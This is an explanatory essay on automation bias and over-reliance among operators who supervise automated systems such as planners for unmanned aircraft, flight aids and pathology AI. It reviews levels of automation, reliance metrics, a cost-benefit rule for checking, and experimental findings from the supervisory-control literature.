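# Automation bias in supervisory control, and whether shared mental models between human and machine reduce it

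## What does the supervisor of an autonomous system do?

In supervisory control, a machine does the continuous work while a person monitors it and occasionally intervenes. Airline pilots work this way when the autopilot is flying, as do operators of power stations and missile batteries. Supervisors sometimes follow an automated system when it is wrong, even with the evidence against it on the screen in front of them, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. One proposed remedy is a shared mental model, in which the person and the machine have compatible models of the task and of each other. Judging that remedy requires knowing what the supervisor's job is and what counts as doing it badly.

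The supervisor of an autonomous system plans a course of action, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes to adjust or correct it, and learns from the outcome. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, takes this division into five roles from Sheridan. Better planning and instruction reduce the need for later correction. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) nevertheless described a growing class of jobs that combined heavy responsibility with very little to do. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from undersea robotics. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulators, and proposed a scale of automation that researchers still use.

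### One operator, four aircraft

Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* describes a simulated mission from the mid-2000s in which one person supervised four unmanned aircraft. The aircraft had to destroy a set of air-defence targets, each within its own time window, and took off with routes and targets already assigned. The operator followed them on a map, changed the plan when a threat area appeared or an aircraft developed a fault, and answered questions from commanders in a chat window. An aircraft could survey the damage after a strike if the operator had scheduled a survey. The examples below add an automated planner to this mission. An automated planner is software that proposes or executes a course of action, and here it draws the routes and sets the strike and survey times.

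Cummings and Mitchell describe the control of an unmanned aircraft as a set of nested loops. The innermost loop is guidance and motion control, which keeps the aircraft flying. The next loop is navigation, which gets the aircraft to its waypoints on time and keeps it out of threat areas and no-fly zones. The outermost loop is mission and payload management, which includes deciding which target to strike and when, and interpreting the images the aircraft sends back. Someone or something must also monitor the health of the whole system throughout.

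If an inner loop fails, the loops outside it fail too. For example, a stalled aircraft cannot reach its target on time. A person flying by hand must therefore attend to flying first, and can give navigation and the mission only the attention that is left. Someone flying four aircraft by hand would have none left, so Cummings and Mitchell automated all of the flying and part of the navigation, and varied only the help that operators received with the outermost loop, which manages the mission. Changes in the mission's purpose are also handled in this loop. If a commander cancels a target, the aircraft may need a new task, but the way it stays in the air is the same.

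### Levels of automation

Even in the outermost loop, the machine's share of each decision can vary. This share is called the level of automation, and Sheridan and Verplank's scale divides it into ten steps.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The human decides and acts without help |
| 2 | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
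| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves: *management by consent* |
| 6 | The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts: *management by exception* |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the human only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts, and itself determines whether to inform the human |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts alone, ignoring the human |

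Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan explain in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that the Patriot air-defence missile system has a mode for each of the two middle arrangements. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve every launch (consent). In automatic mode, the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision (exception). The most automated version of the four-aircraft simulation also ran by exception. A box appeared up to 30 seconds before each arming or firing, which went ahead unless the operator used the box to veto it.

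Consent (level 5) and exception (level 6) are adjacent levels of automation, but they differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. Under consent, the strike waits for the operator's approval, so a distracted operator delays it. Under exception, the strike goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it, so a mistaken strike can go through because the operator wasn't paying attention.

A single level of automation rarely describes a whole system. The four aircraft fly themselves at close to level 10, while their weapons may wait for approval at level 5. Cummings and colleagues describe a refinement from 2000 that splits any task into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, and gives each stage its own level. They also note that too much automation lets skills decay and leaves the operator slow to diagnose a failure and take over, while too little overloads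 working memory with routine tasks.

### The ways of relying wrongly

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. For example, the planner might propose a strike on a target that headquarters cancelled in the chat window ten minutes earlier, and the operator might approve it without looking at the chat. Cummings and Mitchell define the bias slightly more narrowly, as failing to seek evidence against the computer's recommendation.

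*Complacency* is monitoring an automated system less closely than its risk of failure warrants. An operator who checks an aircraft's navigation every five minutes, when it fails often enough to need a check every minute, is complacent even if nothing goes wrong. Complacency differs from automation bias, which concerns how a person uses the machine's advice when making a decision. Researchers usually studied the two separately until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) proposed a single explanation of both based on attention.

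The resulting mistakes come in two kinds. A *commission error* is following wrong machine advice or letting a wrong machine action go ahead, as with the strike on the cancelled target. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an aircraft stops carrying out its plan, no alarm sounds, and the operator does not notice.

Real cases fit these categories less neatly. Cummings and Mitchell counted as a commission error any weapon released on a wrong target, typically one that a chat message had removed from the list. But participants who worked at level 1, with no recommendation to follow and no automatic firing to veto, also made that error, so the count mixes failures of supervision with failures to keep up. Another operator left one aircraft circling at a target for nearly five minutes before he realised that it had stopped executing its mission. Cummings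 and Mitchell attributed the delay to overload, since he was trying to handle all four aircraft at once, although it resembles an omission error. To attribute such an error to the automation, one has to show that the person would have caught the problem without the automation.

*Over-reliance* is accepting a machine's output when it is wrong and the operator could have found that out with reasonable effort. An operator who approves a route through a threat area plainly visible on the map is over-relying on the planner, but one who approves a route based on a faulty sensor that nobody in the control room can check is not. Many studies leave out the condition that the operator could have found the error. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI advice, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice. They call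 the opposite failure *under-reliance*, which is rejecting correct advice, as when an operator refuses the planner's sound proposal to move a strike forward and then misses the window.

### What the operator knows

A supervisor's choices depend partly on *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. For example, an operator sees that an aircraft has stopped moving, understands that it is waiting for a command, and foresees that it will miss its target in four minutes. Cummings and Mitchell tested operators' situation awareness by sending them questions through the chat window during the mission and scoring the answers.

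A *mental model* is a person's internal account of how something works, used to explain and predict it. Situation awareness goes out of date within minutes, while a mental model lasts from one mission to the next and shapes how the operator interprets each new event. It can also mislead the operator. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost coolant, but no instrument showed the coolant level in the core. According to Cummings and colleagues, the operators faced hundreds of alarms, settled on several wrong hypotheses, and ignored some of the information that did not fit their model of the plant.

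### Scoring reliance

Raees and Papangelis warn against measuring reliance by asking people how much they trust the machine, because trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. An operator may distrust a planner and still use it because there is no time to do anything else. Counting how often people agree with the machine is hardly better, as a set of invented numbers shows.

Suppose the planner makes 100 proposals in the course of several missions, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. The operator accepts 84 of the right ones and rejects 6. Of the wrong ones the operator accepts 8, and catches and corrects 2. Agreement stands at 92%, which sounds like sensible use of a good tool. Splitting the count by whether the planner was right gives a different impression:

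- share of wrong proposals accepted (over-reliance): 8 of 10, or 80%
- share of right proposals rejected (under-reliance): 6 of 90, or about 7%

An operator who approved every proposal unread would score 100% on agreement and 0% on under-reliance, but would catch no errors. A test therefore needs to measure both over-reliance, the rate at which operators accept wrong proposals, and under-reliance, the rate at which they reject correct ones. It also needs enough wrong proposals to estimate over-reliance, and ten would be too few to do so precisely.

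Another score requires recording the operator's own judgement before the advice arrives. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes. A person who starts out right and receives wrong advice can hold firm (correct self-reliance) or give way (over-reliance). A person who starts out wrong and receives right advice can change (correct reliance on the AI) or refuse to (incorrect self-reliance). When person and machine agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the machine. In the invented missions, suppose the operator had recorded a correct choice in 7 of the 10 cases where the planner was wrong, then abandoned it in 5 of those 7 after seeing the advice. This is stronger evidence of over-reliance than the 80% figure, because it excludes the cases that the operator would have got wrong anyway.

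*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two simpler measures that use the same set-up. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the machine's. The weight of advice is how far they move towards the machine's answer on a continuous scale. For example, an operator who first expects an aircraft to arrive in 12 minutes, hears 8 from the planner and settles on 9 has moved three-quarters of the way. Both measures have to be calculated separately for right and wrong advice to distinguish good switching from bad.

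The measured rate of over-reliance can depend heavily on the choice of denominator. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams who answered questions with the help of two AI systems. The teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities for help, and the AIs misled them on 1.7% of the occasions when the humans had started out correct. The denominator of the second rate includes occasions when the advice was also right and so could not have misled anyone. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, the over-reliance rate rose above 10%.

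Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis analysed, 20 tested novices and 20 used a sequential procedure, in which participants made the decision in several steps. Most of what this literature reports about reliance comes from people who formed their own judgement before seeing the machine's advice. A supervisor of four aircraft, however, usually sees the machine's plan before forming any view of it, and so has no first judgement to abandon.

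### Better or worse than what?

A *performance downgrade* is a fall in the human-machine team's performance below a stated baseline. Researchers use three baselines, and the same team can meet one but fall below another.

The manual baseline is the human working without the machine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, calls a team's improvement over this baseline human augmentation. The correct-planner baseline is the same team's performance when the planner is right, and comparing against it shows how much performance drops when the planner fails. The best-alone baseline is the human alone or the machine alone, whichever performs better. The 2024 meta-analysis calls beating this baseline synergy. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) uses the term complementarity and defines it as $L_{HAI}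 < \min(L_H, L_{AI})$, where the terms are the error rates of the team, the human and the AI on the same task. Complementarity is a yes-or-no property, so it does not measure how far the team's error rate is from the lower of the other two.

Suppose the operator in the invented missions would have made 70 of the 100 decisions correctly when working manually. The planner alone gets 90 right. The team gets 86 right, because the operator accepts 84 of the planner's correct proposals and corrects 2 of its wrong ones. That is 16 more than the manual baseline and 4 fewer than the best-alone baseline. Measured against the correct-planner baseline, the team's accuracy drops from 93% when the planner is right to 20% when it is wrong. In the ten cases where the planner is wrong, the team makes 2 correct decisions, while the operator alone would have made 7.

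The team fell short by 4 because the operator rejected 6 right proposals and corrected only 2 wrong ones. This shortfall does not measure automation bias, because the planner alone would also have made the 8 mistakes that the operator accepted. An operator who accepted every proposal would have matched the best-alone baseline exactly. Over-reliance only kept the team from improving on that baseline. If the operator had caught 7 of the 10 errors, while still rejecting the same 6 right proposals, the team would have reached 91 and beaten the planner. When the machine is the stronger party, then, a team that falls below the best-alone baseline must have rejected some good advice, and may also have accepted bad advice.

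Results for real teams also depend on the baseline. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI and found that people working with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.53). Compared with the better of human or AI alone, the combinations did worse by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35). Their 2024 meta-analysis, mostly about older kinds of AI, had found the same pattern (g = 0.64 and −0.23). Results varied widely between experiments, and AI agents searched for papers and extracted data for the newer analysis, with only small checks by the researchers. It also left out rule-based decision aids, so it provides little direct evidence about planners like the one in the four-aircraft mission. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's performance alone, so the rest can't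 show whether the human improved on the machine or made its results worse.

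## How does an operator come to over-rely on a planner?

An operator has good reason to check a new planner's plans, but seems to have less reason as more of them succeed. Parasuraman and Manzey explained this decline in checking through attention in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. In their model, how closely an operator attends to the evidence behind a machine's output depends on the person (their attitude to technology, for example), the situation (mainly workload and competing tasks) and the machine (how reliable and consistent it is). If attention lapses without bad consequences, the operator has no reason to correct the lapse, and another becomes more likely. Noticing a failure makes the operator pay closer attention again.

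Inattention of this kind can produce both complacency and automation bias. One operator may stop comparing proposed strikes with the chat log. Another may open the log having already half accepted the planner's proposal, read the message that cancels the target, and fail to take it in.

### A run of successes

It is partly reasonable for an operator to trust a planner more as it produces more correct plans. If the operator starts with no opinion of the planner, then sees *n* correct plans and no wrong ones, the chance that the next plan is correct is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) by Laplace's rule of succession. That is about 92% after 10 plans and 99% after 98.

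An operator who judges a planner by its earlier plans assumes that the next plan comes from the same kind of situation, and that they would have noticed a wrong one. An operator who has stopped checking will notice fewer wrong plans. They may count a route as a success because the aircraft came home, even if the route wasted fuel or passed closer to a missile site than it needed to. The planner's record then looks better than its performance, which encourages the operator to check even less.

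Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of a very short run of successes. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested greenhouse gas emissions figure, and asked them to judge whether the figure was right. The workers were told that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them to control the errors. The first three suggestions were all correct for some workers and all wrong for the others, which made no meaningful difference to how they judged the remaining seven.

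Beck and colleagues considered whether the workers arrived with beliefs too firm for three suggestions to change, or whether they judged each table independently. They also cite contrary evidence from a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues, in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. Three suggestions are far fewer than the hundreds of plans a supervisor sees, so Beck and colleagues' result is weak evidence about trust that builds over months.

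The workers' attitudes to AI did predict their performance. About 1,230 of them had answered a survey on AI and automation at least a week before the task, and those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong suggestions. This correlation held after Beck and colleagues controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, but people who like AI may differ from sceptics in other ways.

### Attention moves elsewhere

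According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency appears when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. In the four-aircraft mission, the operator has to answer a commander's question and deal with a faulty aircraft while the planner seems to be working correctly. Focusing on the tasks that aren't automated is sensible until the planner makes a mistake. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

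Too little work can also harm monitoring. In *Attention and automation*, an article from the early 2000s, Young and Stanton proposed that a person's attentional capacity shrinks when workload falls. On this theory, an operator with nothing to do cannot call on a large reserve of unused attention when the planner fails. Taking away some competing tasks should improve monitoring if those tasks are the problem, but could make it worse if the operator is underloaded.

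In the mid-2010s, Casner and Schooler asked 16 commercial jet pilots to monitor a simulated routine flight in which the automation did the navigating and steering, according to UC Santa Barbara's description of the study. Interruptions broke up the monotony but caused lapses of their own, and the pilots' minds also wandered when nothing interrupted them. The pilots were experienced and highly trained, so inexperience cannot explain the lapses. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker argued in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (2026) that neither training nor motivation can reliably sustain vigilance.

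### Checking takes effort

Some checks on a plan are quick, such as seeing whether a route crosses a threat area on the map. Checking whether the planner has assigned the right aircraft to the right targets takes much longer, because the operator has to work out the alternatives and compare them. The operator is then redoing the planning, so the planner has saved no time. Rejecting a plan takes even more work if the operator must then produce a replacement, whereas approving it usually takes one click.

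Beck and colleagues tested how the effort required to correct a figure affects workers' corrections. Some workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to find the right figure in the table and type it in. Workers with the extra step made fewer corrections, letting more wrong figures through but also wrongly correcting fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but a regression that controlled for workers' characteristics found no difference.

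The extra effort made people less willing to object, so over-reliance rose and under-reliance fell. The abstract of *Bias in the Loop* reports reduced engagement and a greater tendency to accept errors, but omits the fall in under-reliance. Whether the shift does harm depends on how serious each mistake is. It does when a wrong approval means a strike on a cancelled target and a wrong rejection means a few minutes' delay.

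### When is a check worth making?

Since checking costs something, an operator shouldn't check everything. A simple rule is to check a plan when

$$(1-r) \times d \times L > c$$

where *r* is the planner's reliability (the chance that the plan is right), *d* is the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, *L* is the cost of a missed error, and *c* is the cost of the check. The left-hand side is the loss that a check prevents on average. The following numbers are illustrative, with *d* = 0.8, *L* = 500 and *c* = 1.

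| Planner's reliability | Expected benefit of a check | Cost of a check | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.4 | 1 | No |
| 0.99 | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 120 | 1 | Yes |

Checking plans stops being worthwhile once the planner's reliability exceeds 99.75%. An operator who has seen 399 plans, all correct, can reasonably estimate by Laplace's rule that the planner is more reliable than that, and stop checking.

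Now suppose that the planner is 99.9% reliable in familiar conditions but only 70% reliable in unfamiliar ones, such as a new type of air defence, and that one plan in 500 is made in unfamiliar conditions. Its average reliability is about 99.84%. An operator who knows only the average will calculate a benefit of 0.64 per check and never check anything. Yet checking the one unfamiliar plan would be worth 120, and that plan accounts for more than a third of the errors expected across all 500. An operator who relies on the average therefore over-trusts the planner most in unfamiliar conditions, where checking is most valuable. The operator would do far better to check only the unfamiliar plans, but would have to recognise them first.

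The rule leaves out the harm that checking can do. If the operator wrongly rejects 2% of correct plans, and each wrong rejection causes a loss of 200, then at a reliability of 0.99 the expected loss is 0.99 × 0.02 × 200, or about 4, which cancels the benefit of the check.

### Is less monitoring always a bias?

Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected that researchers were too quick to call operators complacent. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, a page on safety investigations, quotes their complaint that calling operators complacent blames them for failing to detect signals. In their view, operators are complacent only if they sample the machine's behaviour less often than an optimal observer would. Under the checking rule and the numbers above, an operator is right to approve plans unchecked when the planner's reliability is 0.999. That operator will still approve about one wrong plan in a thousand,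 so a missed error does not by itself prove complacency.

The optimum is hard to define rigorously, according to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site. In a real control room, nobody knows the exact values of *r*, *d*, *L* and *c*, and some of them change during the shift.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004) calculated the optimal monitoring strategy for a flight simulation in which participants had several tasks and a machine handled one of them. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model gave mixed support to Moray and Inagaki. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the optimum, but their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency from growing trust should have made it less efficient. Unlike the checking rule, this model gave the same optimal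 strategy however reliable the automation was, so whether an operator is judged complacent depends heavily on how a model counts losses.

One reply to Moray and Inagaki is to define adequate checking before observing participants. In a laboratory task, experimenters can list the readings a person needs to confirm the machine's diagnosis, then record which ones participants open. Several experiments on supervised automation have done this. A critic can still object that opening every listed reading every time isn't optimal if each one takes time away from other work.

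A better reply is that the rule's result depends on which reliability goes into it. Monitoring that is optimal for the planner's average reliability can be far too little for current conditions. If something on the screen showed that conditions had changed, a check was worthwhile and took little effort, so skipping it was over-reliance. If nothing did, the operator made a reasonable decision with poor information, and the remedy is to change the system's design. Moray and Inagaki are therefore right that a missed failure alone does not establish a bias, but one could still be shown in other ways.

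### The proposal as an anchor

Even an operator who checks the plan may not judge it independently. *Anchoring* is the tendency for later judgements to stay close to an initial number or proposal. An operator who sees a strike time of 14:20 on the screen will tend to consider times near 14:20, and may never ask whether the strike should wait until evening.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an AI's predictions swayed 28 pathology experts, most of them with over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then estimated the same images again two weeks later with the AI's prediction on the screen. The AI was a working image-recognition model, very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest. In each round, the experts judged half of the images against a ten-second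 countdown.

The AI reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. In a statistical model of the experts' final estimates, their own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44.

Someone who receives independent advice as good as their own judgement should move about halfway towards it, so a weight of 0.44 does not prove a bias. Better evidence of bias comes from a supplementary analysis, in which the experts still moved towards the AI's predictions when these were poor, though less far.

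Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often experts switched from a right answer to a wrong one by following the AI. They used a clinical threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assessments, or about 7%, an expert who had first been on the correct side of the threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29 others, an expert followed it from the wrong side to the correct one. So although the AI reduced the average error, it led experts across the threshold in the wrong direction slightly more often than in the right one.

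The 7% is hard to interpret. Its denominator, like the one in *AI, Take the Wheel*, includes cases in which the AI was right, which makes the rate look lower. But experts who judge the same image twice, two weeks apart, sometimes disagree with themselves, and nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 reversals might have happened anyway.

Time pressure increased the experts' reliance on the AI but not the number of these reversals, which was 19 of 280 assessments both with and without the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance with a variant of the weight of advice, which divides the size of an expert's change in estimate by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the AI's figure. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. However, the measure ignores the direction of the change,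 so an expert who moved from 20% to 10% when the AI predicted 40% would still score 0.25.

When experts followed the AI across the threshold, their estimates were off by 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues took this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. That remains a conjecture, because each group had 19 cases and a wide spread. They also point out that the pressure in a real laboratory comes from a heavy caseload, not a countdown.

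More experienced experts relied on the AI less, so findings from novices may not fully apply to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited their work, while five of the nine that found it used online workers with no stake in the task. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly.

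However, experts differ from online workers in skill as well as incentive. Beck and colleagues tested incentives directly by offering some of their workers a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, and it did not improve accuracy. The bonus was only £0.75, so larger stakes might still matter.

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's proposal is an obvious remedy for anchoring, though it uses up some of the time the machine was meant to save.

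### Lost practice and lost context

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to watch the machine through long quiet periods and take over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens.

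Taking over from the planner requires skills that the operator no longer practises. A person who controls a process by hand makes frequent small corrections and learns how the process responds to each. After a year of supervision, the same person reacts more slowly and is less sure what a correction will do. Bainbridge concluded that operators of highly automated systems need more training than manual operators do, because they intervene rarely and usually in abnormal conditions. She also warned that the first supervisors of a new system rely on skills they learned during years of manual work, and that their successors will lack those skills.

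The operator also loses context. Someone who has been working the process by hand knows what state it is in, what has been odd about it today and what is likely to happen next. An operator who has only been watching must reconstruct all of this before making a good decision, often while an alarm is sounding. In the four-aircraft mission, an operator who built the schedule would remember that one aircraft goes last because its fuel gauge has been unreliable, whereas an operator who only approved the schedule may never have known.

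In the checking rule, lost practice lowers *d*, the chance that a check finds an error, and lost context makes checking harder, which raises *c*. Suppose that after a year of approving plans, the operator's *d* has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2 and *c* has risen from 1 to 3. At a reliability of 0.99, the benefit of a check falls from 4 to 1, which is now less than *c*. The planner hasn't changed, but checking is no longer worth the operator's time because the operator neglected it. A manager who looked only at the current numbers would conclude that the operator was right to stop.

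### What makes planners hard to check

A wrong plan can be harder to spot than a wrong figure in a table, because it can satisfy every test that the planner applies. One reason is that the planner's objective, the score it tries to maximise, is incomplete. It may count only the quantities its designers specified, such as fuel, time and exposure to threats. If a commander mentions in the chat window that a refugee convoy will use a certain road at noon, and nobody enters this into the planner, the highest-scoring plan may put a strike on that road at noon, and the display will show no fault in it.

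People also most often miss errors that they can detect only if they know the purpose of the task. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers caught 82% of the suggestions with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of those that broke the rules on which emissions to count. An average *d* can therefore be much higher than the *d* for the errors that matter most with a planner.

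Planners can also return a plan that is only locally best. Many of them start from a workable schedule, try small changes, keep those that raise the score, and stop when no small change helps. A much better schedule may require moving three targets between aircraft at once, even though moving any one of them alone lowers the score. An operator who tests the plan by adjusting it slightly will see the score fall each time and wrongly conclude that the plan is as good as it can be. Carrying out the plan will not correct this impression, because the operator sees only how the chosen plan turned out, not how the better one would have.

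An operator cannot compare all the alternatives within a 30-second veto window. There are 6,652,800 ways to divide eight targets among four aircraft and put each aircraft's targets in order, even before choosing routes and strike times. Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that when a computer considers more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and a plan that meets every constraint in the planner's software usually does.

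## What have experiments on supervised automation found?

In a typical experiment, researchers give people an automated aid that usually works, make it fail at chosen moments, and count how many failures people catch. The best-known experiments date from the 1990s and used simple flight simulators.

### Constant and varying reliability

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people a flight simulation on a personal computer. In four 30-minute sessions, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

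After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, participants in both conditions detected failures very efficiently.

This result supports the idea that manual tasks draw attention away from automated ones. It is less clear that complacency grows only out of a run of successes, because some participants with constant reliability had an automated routine whose reliability was constantly low. Variation may keep people alert, since they cannot settle into a fixed habit of checking. Parasuraman and colleagues interpreted the missed failures as complacency, but they measured detection, and as Moray and Inagaki object, a missed failure does not prove that someone looked too rarely.

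### With and without an aid

Everyone in that experiment had automation, so it could not show whether people working by hand would have caught the same failures. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported an experiment that included people working by hand. Skitka describes this experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

Eighty undergraduates flew a simple simulator for eight trials of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep their aircraft's symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on the map, and pressed other buttons when gauges moved into the red. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers warned the aided group that the aid could fail and told them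 that the gauges and map were always right.

On the six unannounced events, the aided group made an average of 2.44 omission errors (41%), while the unaided group made 0.18 (3%). The aided group also made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions (65%). Only one person followed none of them, and nearly a quarter of the group followed all six. The correct information was on the same screen and could be read at a glance, so this was over-reliance even under the strict definition.

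In one sentence of her discussion, Skitka gives the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but her average of 2.44 misses out of six means 59% were correct. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a trade-press account of the published paper, also reports the 41% omission rate.

Despite these errors, the aided group performed better overall. The table gives the average number of correct responses, with the middle row calculated from the other two.

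| Events | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| 12 on which the aid was silent or wrong | 11.83 | 5.64 |
| All 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 |

The aid added about 11 correct responses when it worked and cost about 6 when it failed. Per event, that is a gain of 0.127 when the aid is right and a loss of 0.516 when it fails. If *f* is the share of events on which it fails, its average benefit per event is

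$$0.127(1-f) - 0.516f$$

which is positive as long as *f* is below about 20%. In the experiment it was 12%. This calculation assumes that people would rely on a less reliable aid just as much, when in fact they might check it more. It also counts every error equally. If an error when the aid failed cost more than 1.8 times as much as an error in routine work, this aid did more harm than good.

The aid announced 94% of events, but participants estimated on average that it had announced only 81%, so an exaggerated belief in its reliability cannot explain their errors. Their low estimate gave them more reason to check, yet they still missed four in ten of the unannounced events. Participants who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. Those who thought that it often failed made fewer errors, although the cause may run the other way, because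 people who check more notice more failures.

The aid also did not visibly free up attention for other work. Even if the aided group checked the gauges less, they were no better than the unaided group at keeping the aircraft on target, and they found the session just as difficult.

Skitka then tested whether a second person would help, comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs made about as many errors. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid made no difference either. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six to 2.59 but had no effect on omission errors, possibly because a forewarned person can check a wrong instruction but has no cue to check anything when the aid is silent.

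Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots wrote that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

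### The trade-off between routine work and failure

The aid in the 1999 experiment improved routine performance and worsened performance when it failed. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues, found that automating more of a task makes both effects larger. With more automation, people performed better in routine work and had a somewhat lower workload, but performed worse when the automation failed and had poorer situation awareness. The harm was most likely to appear once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. Automated planners select actions, so this finding applies directly to the people who supervise them.

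Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether the result holds outside simplified tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported that the trade-off did not appear among professional operators in a simulated nuclear control room. One plausible reason is that a trained crew with written procedures and many independent instruments can recover from failures that a student working alone with a joystick could not.

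Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study did not properly test the trade-off. A proper test requires automation that improves routine work and then fails in a way the operator has to handle. If greater automation makes no difference to routine work, finding no extra harm when it fails is weak evidence against the trade-off. The trade-off is well supported in simplified tasks, but its size in real control rooms is still uncertain.

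### Wrong targets in the four-aircraft mission

The four-aircraft experiment by Cummings and Mitchell looks at first like an example of this trade-off, because the group with the most automation scored well overall but destroyed several wrong targets. The 12 participants were students, reserve officer trainees and active-duty military personnel, with an average age of 26. Three of them worked at each of four levels of automation:

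- The table group read the schedule as text and fired the weapons themselves.
- The timeline group did the same work with the schedule drawn as a coloured timeline.
- The recommendation group had the timeline and a computer that highlighted periods when several aircraft would need attention at once, and suggested moving a strike.
- The exception group had the timeline and a computer that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it.

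After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each participant flew two 30-minute missions, one with 7 unexpected events, such as new threat areas, and one with 13. Scores were significantly lower in the busier mission. Participants destroyed a total of seven wrong targets in the busier mission and one in the quieter mission, also a significant difference (p = 0.034). The busier mission gave each participant nominally three chances to make this error instead of two, which explains only a small part of the difference.

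Cummings and Mitchell concluded that the exception group showed evidence of automation bias. In their view, these operators were content to let the computer fire without checking its targets against the latest orders. The exception group destroyed more wrong targets than the timeline and recommendation groups, but so did the table group, which had no automatic firing to trust.

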